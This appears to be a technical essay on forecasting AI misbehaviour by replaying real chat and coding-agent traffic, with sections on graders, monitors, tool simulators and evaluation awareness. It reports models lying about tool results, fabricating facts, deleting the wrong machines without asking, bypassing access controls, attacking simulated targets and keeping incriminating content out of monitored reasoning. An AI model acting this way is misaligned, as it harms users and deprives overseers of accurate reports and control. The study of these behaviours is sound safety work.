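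Switching once a day avoids this if budgets reset overnight, but it leaves few periods to compare. Liu and colleagues found that a switchback test detected effects about 5% of the time when LinkedIn's budget-split test would detect them 80% of the time. That is no more often than the switchback test would report an effect when there was none. Shekhar and Howard propose switching each exchange by the hour for two to four weeks. This gives many more periods, but if an advertiser has one daily budget for several exchanges, a change on one could still affect the others.

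Budget-split tests have found losses worth millions of dollars a year that LinkedIn's campaign-level tests missed. *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria* compares 99 tests, run in parallel in separate parts of the market, with ordinary budget-split tests and finds satisfactory but imperfect agreement.

Even when the budget is split, both halves of a campaign have the same settings, so an advertiser that changes its bid is reacting to a mixture of the two policies. Chawla and colleagues make the same point about ordinary A/B tests of auctions.

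To see the full reaction, the operator has to change all the auctions in a market and leave other markets alone. Ostrovsky and Schwarz did this with keywords, so an advertiser on an affected keyword faced the new reserve whenever it bid there, but advertisers can still move money between keywords.

### Launching on replay alone

Skipping a live test is easiest to justify for small changes that the operator can reverse. Advertisers have little reason to rethink their bids if reserve prices rise by 1%. Any loss should be small, and the operator can restore the old setting within minutes. A test could take up weeks of traffic that could be used to test a more promising change, and it might not detect such a small effect.

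This argument limits the size of the loss, but it doesn't show that the change is an improvement. In Bottou and colleagues' formula, the gain with fixed bids and the effect of advertisers' reactions are both proportional to the size of the change. If the three advertisers had cut their bids by 1% instead of 0.4%, their reactions would have cost 0.6% of revenue, outweighing the 0.5% gain. Halving the rise in reserves would then only halve the loss. Twenty changes that each lose 0.5% would together cost 9.5% of revenue, even if each had shown a gain in replay.

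The operator also has to notice a problem before reversing a change. Without a control group, ordinary week-to-week variation can hide a 1% fall. An operator who does notice can restore the old reserve price at once, but advertisers may take weeks to return to their old bids.

Launching without a test makes most sense when the replay produces the same ads and prices as before on every logged page, as it should after a rewrite of the auction code. Bidders and users then have almost nothing to react to, and the main risk is a kind of request that the log doesn't contain. Skipping the test can also be reasonable for a small adjustment within a range that earlier live tests have covered, because the operator already knows roughly how far live results fell short of the replay's predictions. Shekhar and Howard's framework would require a new live test in both cases, which seems too strict for an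 operator that makes hundreds of such changes a year.

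## Replaying conversations through a new language model

An operator that replays an auction may not know whether people would click on the new ads. But a developer that replays conversations to measure how often a new model misbehaves can generate the new model's replies and grade them, so it doesn't need propensities or overlap between the two models' replies.

If the developer wanted to forecast thumbs-up ratings, the outcome would again be missing, because only the user can supply a rating and the user never saw the new reply.

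### Five steps

Three OpenAI researchers published an early version of the method in December 2025, in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. "Production" means live service, and "evaluation awareness" means that a model recognises a test as a test. The June 2026 study by Williams and colleagues reuses the early version's categories of misaligned behaviour, slightly refined. Its procedure has five steps:

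1. Draw prefixes, which are conversations cut off after one of the user's messages, at random from recent traffic.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to live service.
3. Run an automated search over the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for every category, and count the flagged replies. The share flagged in each category is the forecast.
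5. If the developer releases the model, run the same graders on its live replies and compare the results with the forecast.

The candidate writes only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

The forecast describes what the model writes, which isn't always what users see. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), that model's safety report, notes that other safeguards also act on replies, so violations in the live service should be rarer than forecast.

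### A grader can be wrong twice

Every rate in the study measures how often the grader flagged replies. The grader, an earlier OpenAI model called GPT-5 Thinking, read each conversation and labelled the final reply. When checking for misaligned behaviour, it could also read the candidate's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Some categories depend on this reasoning. For example, a reply counts as "fabricated facts" if the model presents something as true although its reasoning indicates that it isn't.

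Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also allows the forecast and the measured rate to agree when both are wrong. Suppose the old model deceives the user in 100 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches 90 of them. The new model deceives twice as often, but its reasoning shows fewer signs of it, so the grader catches only 80 of the 200. The forecast and the rate measured after release are both 80 per 100,000. The developer would conclude that the forecast was accurate and that deception had fallen by 11%, although it had doubled.

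False alarms can also hide most of an improvement in a rare behaviour. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 break a rule, and the grader catches all 10 but wrongly flags 0.05% of the others. It flags about 60 replies, 50 of which don't break the rule. A new model that never broke the rule would still get about 50 flags, only a sixth fewer.

Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, but some categories are harder to grade. In April 2026, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms for fabricated facts, and that the effect might differ between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. This kind of error may also differ between forecast and outcome, because the simulated model replies to the altered conversation, whereas the live model replied to the original.

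OpenAI has published more detailed tests of a separate monitor, which it uses on its own employees' coding sessions. The monitor scores misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It was run ten times on each of 21 real sessions that staff had rated as level 3, and it gave at least a 3 in 97.6% of those runs. For 63 borderline sessions, the figure was 69%. The researchers then removed the description of each session's type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a type that nobody had foreseen. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3. Staff mainly review cases scored 3 or 4, so they could miss many serious cases of an unfamiliar type. Such tests also can't count misbehaviour that neither the monitor nor the staff noticed.

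### The traffic and the baselines

The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each are with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models are the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they reply. The study simulated the deployment of each model after GPT-5 using conversations with an earlier model.

The researchers used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the developer API and the coding tool Codex. For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with file attachments. The measurements after release have the same gaps, so the comparison is fair for this traffic. But it gives little evidence of how often a model misbehaves in other uses, such as processing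 contracts for a company.

The 20 categories include 11 kinds of disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment and help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler ways of forecasting.

One was OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" test, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the content categories. The share of these prompts that a model fails is far higher than its live rate of misbehaviour, so the researchers needed a way to convert one into the other. For each category, they fitted the equation

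log(live rate) = α · log(failure rate on the test) + β

to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used it to forecast the live rate of GPT-5.4. With only three points for two unknowns, the fit is fragile. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent crime, so the equation gave a live rate of 0.7 per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4.

A model can also score worse on a hard test without behaving measurably worse in live use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to that model, describes a test in which simulated users try to draw out harmful replies about self-harm. The updated model gave acceptable replies 90.1% of the time, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced, but OpenAI saw no increase in harmful replies in live experiments.

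The other baseline was to assume that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. This requires no new measurements, because the developer already has the previous model's rates.

### Predicting the direction of change

Nine categories across three releases give 27 changes in live rates, 13 of which were increases or decreases of at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of those 13, and the difficult prompts did so for 7. The simulation's one error was predicting that sexual content would become rarer in GPT-5.2, when the live rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

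Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in one category, extremism. Neither the first three models nor GPT-5.4 failed any of the prompts in that category, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. The simulation predicted all three changes correctly, although the numbers were tiny. At its forecast of 1.3 per 100,000, a run of 200,000 replies would contain two or three cases.

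Only 4 of the 13 large changes came with GPT-5.4, the one model for which the researchers finalized their forecasts before seeing the outcomes. Forecasts from the simulation were right for all four, and those from the difficult prompts were right for two. The other nine changes come from retrospective studies, which are weaker evidence because the researchers could already have known the outcomes.

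For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, which is little better than chance. Small changes matter less for a release decision, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which changes will be large.

### Failing to beat the previous model's rates

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Over 60 combinations of category and model, forecast and live rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling from 5 to 10 the same as one from 100 to 200. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7.

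These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 misrepresented its work in 259 of every 100,000 replies and praised or assisted extremism in about 5. Any method that reflects which categories are common will get a high correlation. The published rates for GPT-5.4 alone give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, with a median error of about 1.5-fold for both.

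In the formal test, the simulation was more accurate than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Two categories show how a method can predict large changes well and still fail this test.

"Lying about tools" means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. GPT-5.2 did this in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the live rate was 207. A developer relying on the old rate would have missed a threefold rise. GPT-5.2 fabricated facts in 268 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a fall to 127 for GPT-5.4, but the live rate rose to 322. The old rate was a much better predictor than the simulation in this case, because the rate changed relatively little.

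The same pattern holds more widely. The simulation predicted the new live rate better than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a fixed bias in their pipeline. When the rate changes little, the old rate is already a close prediction, so the bias is enough to make the simulation less accurate.

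This split favours the simulation, though, because it sorts the categories by what happened after release, and the old rates are bound to predict badly in the categories that changed most. Before release, a developer could only have sorted them by the forecast. In eight categories, the simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The live rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them. The three mistakes were harassment, fabricated facts and *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched the web.

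The harassment rates show how the fixed bias causes such mistakes. The simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the live rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's live rate suggests a fall of 35%, while comparing the two simulated rates suggests a fall of 3%, which is closer to the real rise of 13%. The researchers' count of 12 in 13 uses pairs of simulated rates like these, so much of the bias cancels out, as it does when Genie simulates both the old and the new auction.

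A developer could therefore multiply the old live rate by the simulated change. For GPT-5.4, this would have moved the harassment forecast from 37 to 54 and the hate forecast from 25 to 31, closer to the live rate of 39. But it would have made the forecast for sexual content worse, moving it from 92 to 81 when the true rate was 110.

### How the scoring rule weighs the categories

The researchers chose their scoring rule, *binomial negative log-likelihood*, in advance. It penalises a forecast according to how surprising the observed flags would be if the forecast were right. For a forecast rate p, each flagged reply adds −log(p) to the penalty and each unflagged reply adds −log(1 − p). The average penalty is lowest when p equals the observed rate.

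For lying about tools, each flagged reply adds 6.22 to the log loss under the simulation's forecast of 198 per 100,000 and 7.34 under the old rate of 65. Over the 207 flagged replies, the forecast's loss is about 231 lower. The unflagged replies together add about 198 under the forecast and 65 under the old rate, which reduces the forecast's advantage by 133. The simulation's total loss is therefore lower by about 97 per 100,000 replies.

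A forecast of zero would get an infinite penalty if even one case occurred. To avoid this, the researchers add half a case to every count and one to the number of replies, a correction called *Jeffreys smoothing*.

The table shows the eight categories that affected the result most. A negative difference means that the simulation did better than GPT-5.2's rate.

| Category | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live | Difference in penalty per 100,000 replies |
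|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | +6.4 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
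| Other 12 categories | | | | −6.2 |
| Total | | | | +64.6 |

The large success on tools and the large failure on fabricated facts almost cancel out, and calculator hacking makes the total unfavorable to the simulation. The other categories affect the total much less. This scoring penalizes an error in a common category far more than an equally large relative error in a rare one. The simulation predicted the rise in extremism better than the old rate did, but this improved its total by only 1.4. If extremism does more harm per reply than needless requests for confirmation, ranking the categories by penalty does not rank them by importance.

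The researchers used a *sign-flip test* to get the p-value. If the two methods were equally good, each of the 20 differences would be as likely to favour one as the other. The p-value is the share of all 1,048,576 combinations of signs in which the simulation would do at least as well as it really did, which was 66%. The study therefore offers no statistical support for preferring the simulation overall. It doesn't show that the old rates are just as good either, because three categories dominate the total and a real advantage would have been hard to detect.

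The simulation was more accurate than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Most of its advantage came from two categories, non-violent crime and sexual content, where the fitted equation's predictions were far too low.

### What the researchers registered, and when

Williams and colleagues recorded their forecasts and tests in advance on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, but they revised the forecasts once and corrected errors later. They report the results at each stage.

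| Stage | Against the previous model's rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release, outcomes unseen | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, errors corrected after seeing outcomes | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

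The team revised its forecasts in April after making the simulation more realistic. It kept the same categories, tests and measurement period, which ran from 7 to 21 days after release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, which protects against choosing forecasts to fit the results. But the April forecasts came too late to inform the release decision, and the March forecasts, which were early enough, beat neither baseline at the usual 5% threshold.

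After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes, both favouring the simulation. One was in the code that turned the difficult prompts into rates. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. With 74 as the old rate, the simulation's forecast of 127 looked like a good prediction of a rise, and the simulation came out ahead by about 121 per 100,000 replies. With the correct figure it was behind by 100, and this correction accounts for the whole change from p = 0.20 to p = 0.66.

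The corrections were necessary, and the researchers are open about how the corrections affected the result. They say the final p = 0.047 does not confirm a registered hypothesis, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

In its public announcement, OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered without mentioning the April revision. It compares the simulation with the baselines only where rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and doesn't report that the simulation failed to beat the old rates overall.

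### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI says it has used the simulations to find blind spots in its other tests and to inform mitigations and release decisions. Its system cards show how it presents the forecasts but add little evidence of their accuracy.

In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI forecast that a grader would flag 56 of every 100,000 replies for harassment. It called the pipeline experimental and warned of significant biases, because simulated and live rates differed even when GPT-5.4 replied again in its own past conversations. OpenAI claimed only that in earlier research it had been able to predict whether a rate would rise very significantly.

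OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, compares two simulations instead. GPT-5.5 and the new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote replies to the same kind of traffic, past conversations with GPT-5.5. Overall, the simulations predicted about as much disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5. Sexual content was the only disallowed category with a statistically significant increase, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI judged that the rate was still low enough and that the increase didn't materially change the model's risk.

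It also forecast a fall of about 30% in replies that misrepresent completed work. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the rates of misaligned behaviour were off by a median of 1.5-fold. A 30% fall is a 1.4-fold change, which is smaller than this median error, so the forecast is credible only if the simulation's errors affect both models about equally. The company tested each category at a significance level of 10% without correcting for the number of tests. With ten categories and no real changes, about one would look significant by chance.

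The July card could have checked the forecasts for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI says it had changed the pipeline too much for a fair comparison. The forecast harassment rate fell from 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 in April to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, yet the July simulations found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, which suggests that the measurements had changed a lot. To build a track record, a developer has to keep an old version of its pipeline running long enough to score the old forecasts, much as Bing keeps old auction code to replay old logs.

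OpenAI did compare one later forecast with live behaviour. It simulated GPT-5.6 Sol on employees' coding sessions, using another model to imitate the tools. The simulation predicted more misbehaviour at severity level 3, which covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI says it saw increases of similar size when monitoring real use inside the company. Some of the replayed sessions came from a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the inputs probably resembled real use more closely than they would for an entirely new model.

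OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes another simulation of employees' coding sessions, but its sections on model safety and alignment contain no ChatGPT forecast. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted the same 54,218 tasks. The monitor rated 34 of Astra's attempts at severity 3 or higher, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. If the flags are independent, a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

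Part of the drop could still come from the monitor, which relied on the models' chains of thought. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor therefore missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, Astra would get fewer flags both in the simulation and after release. OpenAI's other tests suggest that at least some of the improvement is real. In one, Sol tried to get around a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, in 64% of attempts, against 19% for Astra. OpenAI also expects that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions without reading the reasoning. Subtler misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor work, is harder to detect that way, so a low forecast for it is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

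## Tools, serving conditions and signs of being tested

In a replay, the candidate model gets a real message, but its reply also depends on the software around it. That software supplies the model's standing instructions, controls which tools it can use, runs those tools and generates the text. If any of this differs from live service, the reply may differ too. Bing dealt with the same problem by running one library of auction code both offline and live. A chatbot's developer can do the same, but a web search or a coding session also depends on websites, files and services outside the shared code.

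### Splitting the error in two

After GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI could compare the live rate of each kind of misbehaviour with a forecast made by replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations with GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues then added a self-replay, in which GPT-5.4 wrote new replies in its own live conversations. The self-replay uses the same model and conversations as live service, so apart from chance, any gap between its rate and the live rate comes from the offline environment. The gap between the self-replay and the forecast comes from the forecast's older conversations, because both use the same model and environment.

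Suppose the forecast is 20 cases per 100,000 replies, the self-replay gives 30 and the live rate is 60. The older conversations made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.5 and the environment made it too low by another factor of 2, for a total factor of 3. If the forecast had been 45, the older conversations would have made it 1.5 times too high, and it would be too low overall by a factor of only 1.33. A forecast can therefore be accurate even when the environment is poor, because the two errors can offset each other.

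For GPT-5.4, the environment caused the largest errors. The worst error was 21-fold, but with a perfect environment it would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers consider this encouraging because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict how people will use a new model.

They suspect the main cause was that the sampling pipeline, the software that runs the model and produces its replies, differed from the one that served users. They say they have since fixed this. But when OpenAI published the results of a self-replay of GPT-5.5 a month later, the typical error was still 1.5-fold. In several categories, the gap between the two rates fell outside the range that OpenAI calculated would contain 90% of gaps if only chance separated them.

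A developer can't self-replay a model it hasn't released, but it can self-replay the current model and look for errors likely to recur. For example, the simulations underestimated harassment for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A replay done before launch also can't include conditions that arise later. OpenAI changed its models' standing instructions and made other adjustments while the models were in service.

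### The calculator-hacking miss

The 21-fold error was for calculator hacking, in which the model passes off arithmetic in its browser tool as a web search. This first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. By GPT-5.2, the live rate was 11.0 per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the live rate was 35.2, more than three times the GPT-5.2 rate.

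The error is too large to be due to chance, since a run of 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the live rate and three or four at the forecast rate. The older conversations can't explain most of it either. If they changed the rate by at most 2.5-fold, the self-replay rate must have been about 4 per 100,000 replies or less, so the environment alone caused the replay to miss at least seven of every eight cases.

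The study doesn't identify which feature of the environment suppressed the behaviour. A model can misuse a browser only if it has one, so a missing or unusual browser tool is an obvious possible cause. But the forecast for lying about tools was close, so a developer would be wrong to distrust every forecast that involves tools. A self-replay of GPT-5.2 would have been a better guide. If it had produced far fewer than 11 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000, the developer would have known not to rely on the forecast for GPT-5.4.

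### Why agents are harder to replay

In chat, the conversation contains most of what the model needs to reply. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one session, and each result depends on the files, the outside services and what the agent has already done. If the old model renamed a file early on and the new model doesn't, many of the recorded tool results no longer apply.

Developers often can't rebuild every outside system as it was when the traffic was logged, and giving the new model access to live systems is dangerous. OpenAI describes an internal session in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work. A replay with live access could cause the kind of damage that the developer is trying to predict.

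Williams and colleagues instead use a second language model as a *tool simulator*. When the candidate model issues a command, the simulator writes the response. With nothing else to go on, it would have to invent the contents of files it has never seen, so they give it four aids:

- It can read the original session. If the candidate issues a command that the old model also issued, the simulator can return the recorded answer, and for a similar command it can adapt that answer. It can also reproduce failures, such as a service that was briefly down. This matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
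- It has a copy of the codebase from the time of the session, including files that the programmer hadn't yet added to the project's version history. The copy sits in an isolated container, where the simulator can run commands that don't need the network and report the real output.
- It can search a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions, which shows what a given tool's answers usually look like.
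- It can read from network services but not change anything on them, so it can look up what a request would probably have returned.

The original session helps less when the candidate takes a very different path. Read access to the real service also doesn't show changes that were only simulated. If the candidate posts a message and then checks whether it arrived, the simulator has to keep track of the message because the real service never received it.

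### Passing a judge

To test the simulator, the researchers replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The original sessions used GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 wrote the new final turns, which could include many tool calls. The researchers gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of each session and the two endings in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, almost exactly the 50% that guessing would give. Each aid also helped on its own.

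The judge caught the unaided simulator 88% of the time, so it had some ability to tell simulated sessions from real ones. But the team had spent eight rounds tuning the simulator's and the judge's instructions against each other, so a different judge might do better. OpenAI reports that in two later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, mistook the simulated ending for the real one about 42% of the time in each. These results show that a judge could pick out the real session somewhat more often than chance, but they don't show that the simulator got worse, because the models and sessions had also changed.

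Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the predicted rates of misbehaviour are right, because the score is an average over all sessions and serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 120 of the 120,000 sessions contain a refused login that would provoke misbehaviour, but every login succeeds in the simulator. The forecast for that misbehaviour would be zero, yet if the judge spotted all 120 of those replays and guessed on the rest, the score would fall only from 50% to 49.95%.

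The judge also assesses whether an answer is believable, but a believable answer can be wrong. OpenAI describes a simulated session in which a user asked GPT-6 Astra to add fake users to a test workspace. The normal route rejected the request, so Astra tried to write the users directly into the database. If the simulator had accepted the first request, the session would have looked just as real, but Astra would have had no access controls to bypass. A simulator that rejected too many requests would make misbehaviour look more common than it is.

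A self-replay tests the rates directly. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on the model's own coding sessions and reported that the rates of misaligned behaviour matched the live ones "just about, within error bars". For rare behaviour, this is a loose match, because the error bars of a run with 5 flags and a run with 10 would overlap even though the rates differed twofold. A self-replay is also the easiest case for the simulator, because GPT-5.4 is likely to repeat many of its original commands and the simulator can copy the recorded answers. The simulator will have to invent more answers for a new model that works differently.

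The choice of sessions may have helped too. OpenAI could use only sessions for which it had the full state of the code, and these may depend less on outside systems than the ones it left out.

Researchers outside OpenAI have started to test simulators against known answers. *EnvSimBench* (2026) uses environments that are ordinary programs, so the correct response to every action is available. Each test item records the state of the environment, an action, the state that followed and the tool's response. Comparing a simulator's output with this record can reveal errors that a judge of realism might accept. Each item covers a single step, though, so the benchmark doesn't measure how mistakes build up over a session with hundreds of tool calls.

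### Does a replay look like a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in live use. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of such recognition in GPT-5.2's live conversations, a self-replay of GPT-5.2 and a range of conventional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and classified it as real use or an evaluation. Other monitors searched the model's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They also searched for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how the model is graded or overseen.

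| Sign | Live traffic | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The classifier mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The live conversations it mistook for tests were largely from users trying out the model or wanting help with school assignments. It mistook replayed conversations for tests about equally often, so replaying doesn't seem to add clues that this classifier can recognise.

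The 26.8% is for a group of 15 tests of *scheming*, or covertly working against the developer's aims. Almost all of it comes from one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which supplied around 6,000 of the 10,000 samples. In eight of the 15 tests, GPT-5.2 never mentioned being in an alignment test, yet the classifier identified more than 99% of each test's conversations as evaluations. A model may therefore be able to recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted mentions as a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, and the model's answers when asked as closer to an upper bound.

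GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this comparison, but in a real forecast the candidate model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect that the style isn't its own. The classifier also saw each conversation separately. A stricter test would show it a live reply and a replayed one side by side, as the test of coding sessions did.

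The lower figures for replay may be a sign of poor fidelity. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in about 54 of 299,000 live conversations but only about 21 of 300,000 replayed ones. Someone replying under a forum post by Williams and colleagues wrote that such remarks can occur when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since the model last looked at it, and suggested that this is why they were rarer in replays without simulated tools. If so, the replay left out some of the errors and unexpected changes that occur in live use, and these can also lead to misbehaviour.

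### Simulated tools give more away

Ahlqvist and colleagues draw on a distinction between suspicion of being tested that comes from the task and suspicion that comes from the environment. Replay largely avoids the first kind because the tasks are real, but simulated tools can still cause the second.

In OpenAI's replay of employees' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so part of the difference may be that Astra generally raises the possibility of being evaluated more often than they do. OpenAI gives more weight to the judge's 42.6%, and says metagaming was almost equally common in live and simulated sessions. But Astra may have recognized simulations that the judge missed. Comparing Astra's replays with its own live sessions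 would separate the model's effect from the environment's.

The replay still raised less suspicion than purpose-built tests did. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran Astra through six purpose-built test environments. The model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum.

Astra's stated suspicion that it was being tested probably doesn't explain why it misbehaved less than Sol in the replay. To match Sol's total, Astra would have needed another 39 serious flags in the roughly 5,200 runs where it showed awareness, a rate more than five times Sol's average. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown awareness, Astra's lead grew slightly, from 53% fewer serious flags to 57% fewer. This check can't rule out an effect of suspicion that Astra didn't write down.

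Ahlqvist and colleagues found a much larger gap between simulated and real sessions. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents a scenario for the model under test and writes the tool responses it receives. They showed another copy of the tested model a Petri transcript and a real one, and asked which was more realistic. Four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google chose the Petri transcript only 1% to 14% of the time. The team raised this to between 6% and 26% by drafting several versions of each simulated step, revising them with feedback from a copy of the tested model, and keeping the most realistic.

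In another experiment, they removed the effect of the task by starting each simulation with the first message from one of 50 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They also tried running the tested model inside the real agent software. Even with the best single method, Anthropic's models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 mistook the simulation for the real session less than 20% of the time. OpenAI's simulator did much better, probably because it had access to the original session and a copy of the code. Its simulations were also easier for the judge to accept as real, since everything before the final turn was real.

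An unrealistic test can overstate one model's misbehaviour and understate another's. When the scenarios were made more realistic, scores for concerning behaviour rose for three of the four models and fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour in the standard scenarios was drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had found evidence of wrongdoing, been bluntly told to stand down and had no one else to turn to. The realistic versions never combined these conditions. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests but went along with similar ones that the realistic versions placed inside routine work.

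Recognising a simulation could also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra difficult security challenges in which other language models simulated every tool. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the assignment and attacked targets on the simulated internet, sometimes trying to slip malicious code into open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, these tests are much weaker evidence about what it would do in live use. But the institute notes that models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking unauthorised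 actions.

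## Old conversations and users' replies to a new model

Even if the offline software matched the live service perfectly, a replay would start from conversations that people had with the old model. The prefixes contain the old model's replies, and its abilities influenced who wrote to it and what they asked for. This logging bias is broader than Yahoo's, because a chat log lacks entire conversations that people would have had only with a different model.

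### Prefixes the old model helped to write

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check a list of figures, and the old model falsely claims to have checked them all. The user then asks which ones were wrong. In a replay, the new model has to continue as if it had made that claim itself. If it maintains the claim, the grader flags the reply, even though the new model might have checked the figures in the first place. Conversely, if the new model tends to make false claims early in a conversation, a replay that starts from the old model's honest replies will not show what those claims lead to.

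Anthropic uses this effect to test its Claude models. It takes real conversations about suicide or self-harm that users shared through a feedback button and has a newer model continue them. Older models sometimes handled these conversations badly, so Anthropic takes the result to measure how well a model recovers, not how it would behave from the start. The table compares the share of appropriate responses in this test with the share in a separate set of multi-turn scenarios.

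| Model | Continuing an older model's conversation | Multi-turn scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 36% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 78% |
| Opus 4.5 | 91% | 86% |

The tests use different prompts, so the old replies explain only part of each gap. The gap was larger for sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of older conversations, but its sycophancy score was at least 70% lower than Opus 4.1's in new conversations led by another model. A developer who saw only the first result would have thought much worse of the model.

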